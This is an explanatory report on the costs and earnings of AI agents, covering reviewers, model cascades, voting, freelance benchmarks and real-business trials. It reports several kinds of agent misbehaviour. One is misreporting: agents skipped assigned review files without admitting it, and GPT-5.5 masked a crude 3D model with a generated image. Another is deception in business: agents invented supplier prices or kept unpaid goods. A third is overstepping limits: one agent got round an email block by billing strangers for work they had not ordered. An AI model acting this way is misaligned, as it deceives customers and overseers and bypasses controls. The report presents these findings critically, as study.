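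AI checkers cost less than people, but they can still use up the savings from a small model. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5 draft short briefs on companies' financial results and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. No errors got through either way. Haiku had made none in 140 briefs, so the agent could have saved money by dropping the review.

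To be 95% confident that an error rate is below some threshold, an agent needs a long run of checked jobs without an error. The number required is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, or 352 jobs for a threshold of 0.85%. Guessing the rate instead is risky. In another part of the experiment, Lijo planted errors in 30% of the drafts but told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer skipped checking altogether in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the true rate, none did.

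### An agent and its checker

Human review is often the largest cost. A 2026 forum analysis of agent economics assumes that a reviewer paid $150 an hour spends 20% of the time the task would take a person. Review then costs $30 per human-equivalent hour, compared with $17.60 for computing in Stakenborg's base case. If computing costs $3.38, as calculated above for Claude Opus 4.8, review would make up 90% of the combined cost.

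The reviewer has to read the failures too, so an agent that succeeds one time in five needs five reviews, on average, for each good result. Together, those reviews cost as much as hiring a person for the whole job. An agent that earns $30 per human-equivalent hour couldn't afford this reviewer even if every attempt succeeded.

The forum analysis therefore considers an agent with an AI checker. The agent takes on 40-hour jobs at $6,000 each and succeeds half the time. The checker would catch 90% of failures if it shared none of the agent's blind spots, but it shares half of them, so it catches only 45%. Out of 100 attempts, 50 fail, and the checker stops 22.5 of those. The agent delivers the remaining 77.5, of which 50, or 64.5%, are good (the analysis gives 64%).

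Two other rows of the published table don't follow from its inputs. The row for a fully independent checker lists 81% good work at $448 per delivery. But a checker that catches 90% of failures would stop 45 of the 50 bad attempts, so 50 of the 55 deliveries (91%) would be good. A delivery also can't cost less than a single attempt, which the table lists at $706. The row for human review lists a cost of $11,724 and a heavy loss, apparently because it is based on an 80-hour job. Elsewhere in the same analysis, a reviewed 40-hour job costs $3,808.

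The corrected table below assumes that customers pay only for good work, that checkers never reject good work, and that the agent tries again until an attempt passes. An AI check costs a tenth as much as an attempt, as the published figures imply.

| Checker | Good deliveries | Cost per delivery | Profit per delivery if failures are free | Profit per delivery if each failure costs $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
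| None | 50% | $706 | $2,294 | −$706 |
| AI, shares half the blind spots | 64.5% | $1,002 | $2,869 | $740 |
| AI, independent | 91% | $1,412 | $4,043 | $3,497 |
| Human who misses nothing | 100% | $3,808 | $2,192 | $2,192 |

Human review is the worst option when failures cost nothing, but when failures are expensive, it beats an AI checker that shares blind spots with the model it checks. An independent AI checker would be the best option in both cases.

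These profits depend on retries succeeding, and retries often fail. If the agent gets only one attempt at each job, a checker only prevents bad deliveries, without producing more good ones. The checker then pays for itself only if a failure costs more than about $314, or $157 for the independent checker.

A checker also does less for a weak model. If the agent succeeds on 20% of attempts instead of 50%, the checker that catches 45% of failures raises the share of good deliveries only to 31%. If the agent succeeds on 80%, the checker raises that share to 88%. Adding a checker to a small model is therefore a poor substitute for using a model that succeeds more often.

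### Shared blind spots

The forum analysis had no measurements to support its 45% catch rate, but later experiments suggest that it was about right. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent approve or reject another's work. The checkers approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic test, so they caught about half. They also rejected some good work, though less than 19% of it. The rate of wrong approvals ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash.

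Agents that check their own work do about as well. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) followed ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agents noticed 61% of their wrong solutions and fixed 49% of the errors they noticed. Only 52% of the solutions that passed their own checks were correct, partly because few of the first solutions were right. If half of an agent's first solutions were right, the same checking would give about 70% good work, and the *TeamBench* rates would give 62% to 67%.

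A checker is less useful when it shares the worker's blind spots. Suppose each overlooks 20% of the possible mistakes in a job. If they miss mistakes independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss exactly the same ones, 20% do, and the checker adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI code review, where both models may have learned from the same data and see only the code.

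Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Upgrading both the worker and the checker may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

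Using a checker from a different family of models helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models and found that checking across families brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. It is less clear how independent such a checker can be. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models, each from a different company, overlapped by only 16% to 21%, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between different kinds of AI judge from different vendors. The two results are compatible because an overlap of 16% to 21% could still be more than chance. Two judges that each erred on a random fifth of cases would share about 11% of their combined errors.

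The evidence a checker looks at probably matters as much as the model it runs. In *TeamBench*, some checkers approved work without opening the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim that it had finished. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which coding agents skipped files they were assigned to review in 68% of runs, usually without admitting it. It also cites tests in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools, and the agents reported 91% of the obvious errors but only 59% of the wrong values that looked plausible. A program that runs the customer's own tests avoids these problems and costs almost nothing.

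### Customers who don't come back

A customer who receives bad work may never order again, so the cost of a failure includes the profit from their future jobs multiplied by the chance that they leave. If a customer would have brought in another $450 of profit and leaves after 30% of failures, each failure costs $135 in lost future profit on average. On the $100 job, this loss alone raises the break-even success rate to 58% for the small model and 62% for the large one.

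The forum analysis simulates two companies that sell two-week jobs done by AI agents. One pays for human review and makes $3,259 per job, while the other skips review and makes $8,492. Each starts with 100 clients, and because agents work day and night, each client receives ten jobs a month. Without review, 98% of clients notice at least one failure every month, and some of them leave.

| Clients who leave after a month with a noticed failure | Unreviewed company's clients after two years | Month when the reviewed company's total profit pulls ahead | Month when its monthly profit pulls ahead |
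|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| 20% | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 30% | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The analysis didn't fit these departure rates to real customers, so the exact months mean little. It is more believable that an agent that works fast also disappoints its customers sooner, and that the extra profit from skipping review doesn't last. But an agent that is nearly out of money may not be able to wait until month 7 for review to pay off.

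A company has much less reason to be careful when its customers buy rarely. The 98% figure implies that a client notices a failure in about one job in three. With 30% of disappointed clients leaving, a company would lose more than 98% of its original clients within a year if it delivered ten jobs a month to each, but about 10% if it delivered one job a year to each. The forum analysis gives annual audits and one-off infrastructure designs as examples of work where this incentive is weak.

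In a one-off sale, the agent has no future business from that buyer to lose. Unless it has to pay compensation or a bad review puts off other buyers, k is close to zero, and a small model that fails most of the time can still be profitable. The customers bear the loss instead, because they spend time checking and redoing the work. Public ratings shift some of that loss back to the agent, but only for failures that customers notice.

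## Using small and large models together

An agent can try a small model first and pay for a large one only when the small one's work isn't good enough, or it can have a large model plan the work and small ones carry it out. At most, this saves the large model's token bill, but the agent can lose more than that because bad work from the small model may cost it the full payment for the job.

### Cascades

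In a cascade, the agent runs the small model first and delivers the result if it passes a check. If it fails, the agent runs the large model on the same job. An early system, FrugalGPT, cut costs by up to 98% this way, according to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026). The savings shrink when the small model often fails, because the agent then pays for both models.

If the check costs g and the agent passes a share d of its jobs up to the large model, the average cost per job is

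cost = c_S + g + d·c_L

On the jobs it passes up, the agent gets the same results as it would from the large model alone, provided the large model starts afresh. Only the small model's delivered work can make things worse. Let b_S be the share of all jobs on which the agent delivers bad work from the small model, and b_L the share on which it delivers the small model's work but the large model would have failed. The cascade earns more than the large model alone when

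(1 − d)c_L − c_S − g > (b_S − b_L)(V + k)

The left side is the money saved. The right side is the number of extra failures per job multiplied by the price of error, V + k.

With a perfect check, the cascade adds no failures, so it is worthwhile if the small model's success rate exceeds (c_S + g)/c_L, the cost of running and checking the small model divided by the cost of running the large one. If that ratio is one twentieth, the small model only has to succeed more than one time in twenty.

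An imperfect check changes this a lot. The table uses the $100 job again, with attempts costing $0.50 for the small model and $10 for the large one, which succeeds 70% of the time. It assumes that checks are free and never reject good work, and that the large model can do everything the small one can.

| Expected profit per job | Small model succeeds 20% of the time | Small model succeeds 50% of the time | 50%, and each failure costs $50 |
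|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | $60 | $60 | $45 |
| Cascade, perfect check | $61.50 | $64.50 | $49.50 |
| Cascade, check misses half the bad work | $40.50 | $57 | $37 |

With the better small model, the cascade beats the large model alone only if the check catches at least 70% of bad work, or 82% if each failure costs $50. The AI checkers described earlier caught about half.

The saving from a cascade is often small. On Vals AI's terminal tasks, a cascade from GPT-5.6 Luna to Claude Opus 5.5 with a perfect, free check would cost about 15.5 cents per task, compared with 50 cents for Opus 5.5 alone. If each task were a $100 job, one extra failure in every 290 would cancel that saving. A cascade can save more when the large model is expensive. At the median costs of Arena's coding tasks, a cascade from Gemini 4 Carbon to Claude Fable 5.2 would save about $21 per task if Carbon succeeded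 70% of the time.

Often the agent has no test, only an estimate of how likely the small model's work is to be right. It should then pass the job up when that estimate is below

p_L − c_L/(V + k)

where p_L is the large model's chance on that particular job. If p_L is 70%, the threshold for the $100 job is 60%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that can pass decisions to a person at a fixed cost. Its threshold is 1 minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of a wrong action, which would be 90% with the same numbers.

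Using 90% here would be a mistake, because the large model can fail too. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found that cascades using confidence scores escalate many questions that later models also get wrong. The agent then pays for the large model and still has no correct answer to sell.

### How cascades have performed

Zellinger and Thomson tested three cascades on hard maths questions. Each began with a different non-reasoning model, which estimated the chance that its answer was right. Questions with low estimates went to Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. Using Qwen3 alone was generally better once a mistake cost more than about $0.10. Cascades looked better when waiting also had a cost, because the first models answered faster. With waiting priced at 50 cents a minute, the cost of a mistake at which Qwen3 alone became the better choice rose to $10.

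The cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. It beat Qwen3 alone even when a mistake cost as much as $10,000, although Llama 3.1 405B did worse by itself than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. Zellinger and Thomson explain this with a formula for a cascade's error rate:

(1 − d)e_S + d·e_L + Cov(D, E_L) − Cov(D, E_S)

Here e_S and e_L are the two models' error rates, D is 1 when the agent passes a question up, and E_S and E_L are 1 when the small or large model is wrong. If the agent passed questions up at random, only the first two terms would remain. The covariances measure how strongly passing a question up is associated with each model getting it wrong. A good first model is therefore one whose uncertainty matches its errors, and Llama 3.1 405B was the best of the three at this. It also graded the answers, which may have biased the result in its favor, though Zellinger and Thomson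 expect the effect to be small because the grader was given the correct answer.

Cascades did better in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which tested them on grading texts against lists of criteria. The first stage was a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Language models cost 16 to 357 times as much for the same grading. A cascade that began with a decision model called Jev matched the best language-model judge at under half its cost on seven of nine sets of texts. A cascade that began with Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, did so on six. When the language models graded a whole list of criteria at once, both numbers fell to four.

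These cascades saved money but added little accuracy. With the vendors' cheaper language models as the second stage, the best Jev cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, so passing those verdicts to them would have corrected very few. When two models share most of their errors, the second is a poor check on the first, but keeping the first model's cheap verdict also does little harm. In the formula for profit, b_S and b_L are then nearly equal. A cascade is most attractive for work on which the large model is only slightly better.

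### Switching models partway through

An agent's job can take hundreds of steps, so the agent may be able to tell before the end that the small model is doing badly, and switch models. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, in which the large model starts the job again from the beginning if the small one hasn't finished within a time limit. This catches jobs on which the small model gets stuck, but not wrong answers that it gives quickly.

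*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead has the small model hand over to the large one when its estimated chance of success drops too low. The cost depends mainly on how accurate that estimate is, and a model can be confident but wrong.

Letting the large model continue from the small one's record can cost more than starting again. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested this with coding agents, using one pair of Claude models and one pair of GPT models. In both pairs, handing over the full record recovered less than half of the large model's advantage in quality. For the Claude pair, handing over cost about four times as much as using the small model throughout, while using the large model throughout cost about twice as much. For the GPT pair, handing over cost about six times as much and using the large model throughout about eight times, so handing over saved some money.

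Giving the large model less of the small model's record helped. On hard tasks, the Claude pair then cost less than the large model alone and recovered 65% to 74% of the large model's advantage over the small one, although each comparison included only about 24 such tasks. The large model probably does better when it doesn't see the small model's mistakes. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, wrong answers in the record led to more wrong answers.

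Starting with the large model and then switching to the small one gave a better balance between cost and quality. Keeping the large model's record helped when switching in this direction.

### Routers

A router chooses a model before any work begins, so the agent never pays for two attempts. If routing costs r and a share f of jobs goes to the large model, the average cost is

cost = r + f·c_L + (1 − f)c_S

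The router has to predict difficulty from the job description alone. Suppose half of the $100 jobs are easy and half are hard. Both models complete every easy job, but the large model completes 40% of the hard ones and the small model completes none. With a free router that was always right, the agent would earn $64.75 per job, slightly more than with the cascade and a perfect check. If the router misjudged one job in five, the agent would earn $60.75, hardly better than the $60 from using the large model alone. Most of that $4 loss comes from sending hard jobs to the small model.

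Routing therefore suits an agent that repeatedly gets the same types of job and has a record of how each model did on them. A router can also turn jobs down. If each failure costs $50, the hard jobs in this example earn nothing on average even with the large model, so the agent might as well decline them.

### A large planner with small workers

A large model can also divide a job into pieces, give each piece to a small model and put the results together. Let P be the cost of the planner, m the number of pieces, w the cost of one attempt at a piece, g the cost of checking it and y the chance that an attempt passes. If the workers retry until each piece passes, and every try has the same chance,

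cost = P + m(w + g)/y

The job succeeds only if the plan is right and no piece contains an unnoticed error. With 20 pieces and a 1% chance of such an error in each, at most 82% of jobs succeed.

Researchers at NVIDIA make the best-known case for this kind of agent in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They argue that a small model can handle most of an agent's calls, because these are narrow and repetitive tasks such as reading a command or filling in a template. They call a model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters. They say that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. A developer can train a small model for one kind of call in a few GPU-hours, using 10,000 to 100,000 examples from the agent's logs.

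"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that small models could reliably take over 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. If all calls were equally long and the small model cost a nineteenth as much as the large one, as Gemini 3 Flash does compared with Claude Fable 5, switching those calls would cut the token bill by 38% to 66%. An agent that spends $6.76 an hour on tokens would save between $2.56 and $4.48 an hour.

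The percentages are judgments about each agent's design, and nobody swapped the models to see whether the agents still worked. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells hardware and software for running models, and the paper cites NVIDIA's own small models and software as evidence. But NVIDIA profits from large models too, so its interest doesn't only favor small ones.

The paper concedes that large, centralised services may still be cheaper, because a specialised small model is harder to keep in constant use. This objection seems especially strong for a self-supporting agent with irregular work, which would probably do better to buy tokens for a general-purpose small model than to use a specialised one.

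*Open models as a gpt-5.4-mini replacement* (Salikhov, 2026) tested an agent that combined two models on 100 online-shop tasks, such as refunds, stock counts and suspicious payments. GPT-5.4-mini ran the main loop, the cheaper GPT-5.4-nano classified requests and formatted answers, and ordinary code handled the most sensitive steps. The agent scored an average of 0.907 out of 1 and cost $1.18 for all 100 tasks. Salikhov then tested ten open-weight models in the same agent, with each one replacing both GPT models. The best, Kimi K2.7, scored 0.868 and cost $2.78, while MiniMax M3 scored 0.825 and cost $1.19.

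Salikhov's result shows that a mixed agent can be both cheap and accurate, but not how much the mixing contributed, because he had tuned the agent to GPT-5.4-mini's weaknesses and didn't report a run with GPT-5.4-mini in both roles. The smaller open-weight models he first tried as helpers failed many tasks. Wrong formats and missed security refusals came largely from the helper role, so an agent that saves a few cents on formatting can fail the whole job.

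### Many attempts and a vote

An agent can also run a small model several times on the same job. If it has a reliable test, it can deliver the first attempt that passes. With up to n attempts, the average cost is

cost = (c + g)[1 − (1 − p)^n]/p

provided every attempt has the same chance of success. Without a test, the agent can take the most common of n answers, which costs n·c.

Erol and colleagues found that applying three-way and four-way votes to the lightweight and large models in their study did not lower the best available cost per success on any of the six problem sets. Having a model criticise and revise its own answer lowered that cost on only two sets, by 24.9% on expert science questions and 6.7% on questions testing for bias. Telling the model to estimate a token budget and stay within it lowered the cost on four sets, by 16.6% to 66.6%.

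The voting result is to be expected. Three votes cost three times as much as one, so they lower the cost per success only if they more than triple the success rate, which is impossible if the model is already right more than a third of the time.

Voting can still raise profit when a customer allows only one delivery. If a 50-cent model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from three runs is right 89.6% of the time. On the $100 job, the agent spends an extra $1 and earns an extra $9.60 on average. If the model makes the same mistakes every time, the extra runs add $1 in costs without raising earnings. The agent must also be able to tell whether two answers agree, which is easy for a number but hard for a 2,000-word article.

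### A million steps with a cheap model

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) achieved far more with voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training, made every move correctly.

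Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt gave the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. A program threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format. It kept calling the model until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of j votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

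p^j / [p^j + (1 − p)^j]

GPT-4.1-mini's error rate on short answers was about one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the formula gives these results for the whole puzzle.

| Lead required | Average calls per move | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 2 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 3 | 99.9% |

So at triple the cost, a job that was certain to fail becomes almost certain to succeed. Voting on each step stops errors from compounding over the job, whereas Erol and colleagues took votes on whole answers to fairly short problems. The lead required to win a vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so total cost grows in proportion to s ln s.

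Voting on each step of a task works only if the steps are tiny. Two votes on a longer piece of work agree only if every move matches, which becomes unlikely as the piece grows. At 90% accuracy per move, voting on 50 moves at a time would cost more than a hundred times as much as voting on each move separately.

Voting also requires errors to differ from one call to the next. In two test runs of GPT-4.1-mini on 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong in both runs. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of shared errors in the full run, but a few moves were still unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step, more votes make failure more likely.

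Meyerson and colleagues advise picking the model with the lowest c/p for a single step, and they also projected the cost of the votes each model would need. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models, although GPT-4.1-nano had cheaper tokens and o3-mini made fewer errors. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but they found its host less reliable.

The model didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle, and working out a plan is often what a customer pays for. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, describes the method as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program could also have produced every move. They report promising early results with agents that vote on how to divide a problem, but only for multiplying large numbers.

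### Jobs that can be split

A job as regular as the Towers of Hanoi should go to an ordinary program, which costs almost nothing to run. Small models are useful for work that also divides into regular steps but needs some understanding of language at each one.

| Paid work | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|
| Sorting, extracting or converting many records | Small model with votes, and a large model for disagreements |
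| Bug fixes with good tests from the customer | Cascade in which the large model starts afresh |
| A steady flow of familiar types of job | Router based on past results |
| A long project with parts that can be tested separately | Large planner with small workers |
| Research, design or writing from a vague brief | Large model throughout |

Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 customer complaints into categories with a small model that costs a tenth of a cent per complaint and is right 99% of the time. One pass costs $10 and leaves about 100 errors. Rerunning the model on each complaint until one category leads by two votes costs about $20.40 in total and leaves about one error if the mistakes are random, so each error removed costs about 11 cents. If the model repeats half of the errors every time, about 50 remain and each error removed costs about 21 cents. Either price is a good deal if the customer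 would otherwise pay someone to find and correct the mistakes.

Software with good tests is also promising, but the parts have to work together. If the planner has to keep reading and repairing the workers' output, it may use more tokens than if it had done the job itself.

Vague, open-ended jobs are the hardest to split between models. There may be no test for the result, two good answers can look completely different, and an early misunderstanding affects everything after it. An agent could still use a small model for parts of the job, such as collecting references or fixing the format. For the rest, the large model's extra tokens will usually cost less than losing the job.

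## What agents have earned in tests and in real markets

Most of the success rates so far come from programming tests that a computer can mark. *Remote Labor Index* covers a wider range of paid work and uses human judges. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and gave AI agents the same briefs and files. The work includes 3D models, architectural drawings, animation, logos, audio, data analysis and web games. The freelancers' prices add up to $143,991.

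The median project paid $200 and took the freelancer 11.5 hours. A few large projects raise the averages to $633 and 28.9 hours. Those averages work out to about $22 per human-equivalent hour, against $120 for the engineers in Ord's comparison.

### Freelance projects

Three judges compare each piece of an agent's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it passes. To pass, the work must meet the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, to a standard that "a reasonable client" would accept. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, and Mazeika and colleagues re-checked every piece that passed. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass on a single attempt, with no feedback from the client.

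The table gives the results from October 2025. The numbers of accepted projects follow from the published percentages.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted | Dollars earned | Average price of accepted projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | $172 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | $295 |
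| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | $105 |

The accepted projects paid an average of $231, close to the median project price but little more than a third of the mean. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, so multiplying its success rate by the mean price would give about twice what it earned.

An attempt cost $2.34 on average and always less than $30. At that average, 240 attempts cost about $560, and four of the six agents each earned more than that. A real agent with these results would also have had more than 230 dissatisfied clients.

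Judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Files that wouldn't open or had the wrong format were also common. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

By July 2026, the best automation rate had risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The center, a nonprofit, developed the index with the company Scale AI.

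Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, put Fable 5 at 16.1% instead, probably because some projects were missing from that score. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, judges could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Passing 35 of 218 gives 16.1%, while passing 38 of all 240 gives 15.8%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists 15.8%, which therefore looks like the complete result.

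Some of the agents' improvement since October comes from better tools and higher spending caps. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, while a second agent criticised its drafts. The cap was $50 per project for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the original tests.

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 may also be partly due to its larger budget. Its budget was three times as large and its tokens cost twice as much, so it could use up to one and a half times as many tokens. The center chose caps that most runs wouldn't reach, but an attempt that did cost $150 would use up three quarters of the median project's price.

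The center tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as people did. A self-supporting agent that relied on a checker like this would deliver a lot of work that customers would reject. On one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to make the attractive picture that was supposed to show it, so a judge has to open the model to notice the flaws.

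Pass rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects took freelancers longer, so formulas based on time horizons don't fit this kind of work. Models can finish hours' worth of digital art or code in minutes, but they can't yet transcribe music, which takes a professional little time. An agent looking for freelance work may gain more by choosing the right type of job than by choosing short jobs.

An agent that chose its jobs well could do better than 15.8%. The index leaves out most content writing because models could already do much of it. But it also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, which are probably harder for an agent than jobs with a complete written brief.

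### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, measures profit directly. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs added these difficulties after running real vending machines.

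The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. It doesn't include the cost of the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives that cost for three models.

| Model | Final balance | Model cost for the year | Profit after model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
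| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

The last column also subtracts the $500 that each model started with.

Astra made about $41 a day before paying for its tokens, which cost $2.20 a day. Sol's tokens cost an eighth as much, and it finished within $400 of Astra after costs. Astra's balance has a margin of error of about $1,070, so neither clearly won. Opus 5.5 cost more than four times as much as Sol and made about $5,600 less.

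These figures probably overstate what a well-designed agent would pay, because Andon Labs calculates them without caching. It says a typical run uses 60 to 100 million tokens "in output", but most of those are probably tokens the model reads. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8. At that price, 60 million would cost $1,500, about three times the whole bill for Opus 5.5.

Two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, finished with $8,314 and $8,164, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6. If their tokens cost an average of $1 per million (an invented figure), a run would cost $60 to $100 and either model would profit by more than $7,500. Andon Labs estimates that Chinese models, including these two, are about 111 days behind Western ones on this test.

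Paying more for a model doesn't reliably lead to a higher balance. Claude Fable 5.1 finished with $5,422, about half as much as Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It also recalled details of the benchmark from a published paper and repeatedly treated suppliers' failures and customers' complaints as parts of a test, so it might behave differently in a real shop.

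All these balances are far below what a person could make. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, which is four times Astra's balance.

Some of the profit also came from conduct that could bring legal trouble or lose customers in a real market. Opus 5.5 invented a previous supplier's prices to bargain with a new one, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. Astra had the highest balance, and Andon Labs never found it lying, so these results don't show that an agent has to cheat to do well.

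Competition reduced profits too. When Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ran machines at the same location, Sol won three of four games, but its average balance fell by 27%, to $10,530.

### New businesses with real money

Agents that started real businesses have done much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each received $300, a computer, a bank account, a way to take payments and 72 hours to make as much money as they could.

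The agents earned nothing from outside customers, although one agent paid itself $5. They used about $2,800 of inference and spent $360 of their starting money. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors.

Inference cost an average of about $5.60 per agent-hour over 504 agent-hours. But almost every agent spent most of its time waiting, having set its program to pause before calling the model again. One waited for more than 40 hours in a row. If the agents were active a third of the time, inference cost about $17 per active hour.

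Some of the agents sent spam. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and offered to rewrite their CVs. After email services blocked Qwen3.8, a large open-weight model, it contacted strangers through a payment company's invoices instead, billing them $12,350 for software audits they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and cancelled the invoices. Even if someone had paid, the money wouldn't have been income from lawful work.

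In an earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, GPT-5.6 Sol took over a simple iPhone app with 61 users. It changed the price six times and paid $99.50 for a campaign of 50 testers to raise the user count. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The total loss was $447, so inference presumably cost the remaining $347 or so. That is about $14 an hour, close to the $13.52 estimated earlier for a busy Opus 4.8.

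The agent read 320.7 million tokens over 1,129 tool calls, an average of about 284,000 per call, compared with under 50,000 per step in the invented 80-step hour. Without caching, those tokens would have cost about $1,600 at $5 per million, so caching seems to have cut the bill by more than three quarters. Summarizing the record more often could probably have cut it further.

The setup partly caused the lack of customers. The agent couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors hampered its attempts to buy advertising. A fault in the bank's card service complicated payments, and the computer froze for three hours.

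Newer models have made a few sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested 15 online businesses, five run by each of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000 and no human help. The agents also had to deliver within 24 hours and offer easy refunds, and they couldn't contact potential customers uninvited. The businesses started on 30 November, and all 15 lost money.

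| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $1,711 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $1,410 |

Total spending here is the revenue plus the combined loss of a model's five businesses, and it excludes inference. At $5.60 per agent-hour, running 15 agents for 77 hours would cost about $6,500, more than twice the $2,742 that the businesses lost before paying for inference.

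All three models lost money, and Astra lost the least because it did so little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

Fable 5.2 came closest to running working businesses. It sold four energy-code reports to builders for a total of $316, and two orders of funeral programmes for $338. But it spent about $156 per sale and brought in an average of $63.

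All the sales came through Google Ads. Of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to cover that spending, not counting inference (assuming extra orders cost nothing to fulfil). Three days is also very little time to improve an advertisement or win repeat customers.

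### Office shops and online services

The clearest real profit came from Project Vend, a small automated store with customers nearby. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The store made sharp losses in April and May but became profitable in its later phase, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. It sold large numbers of stress balls at a profit but lost 50% on each branded hat.

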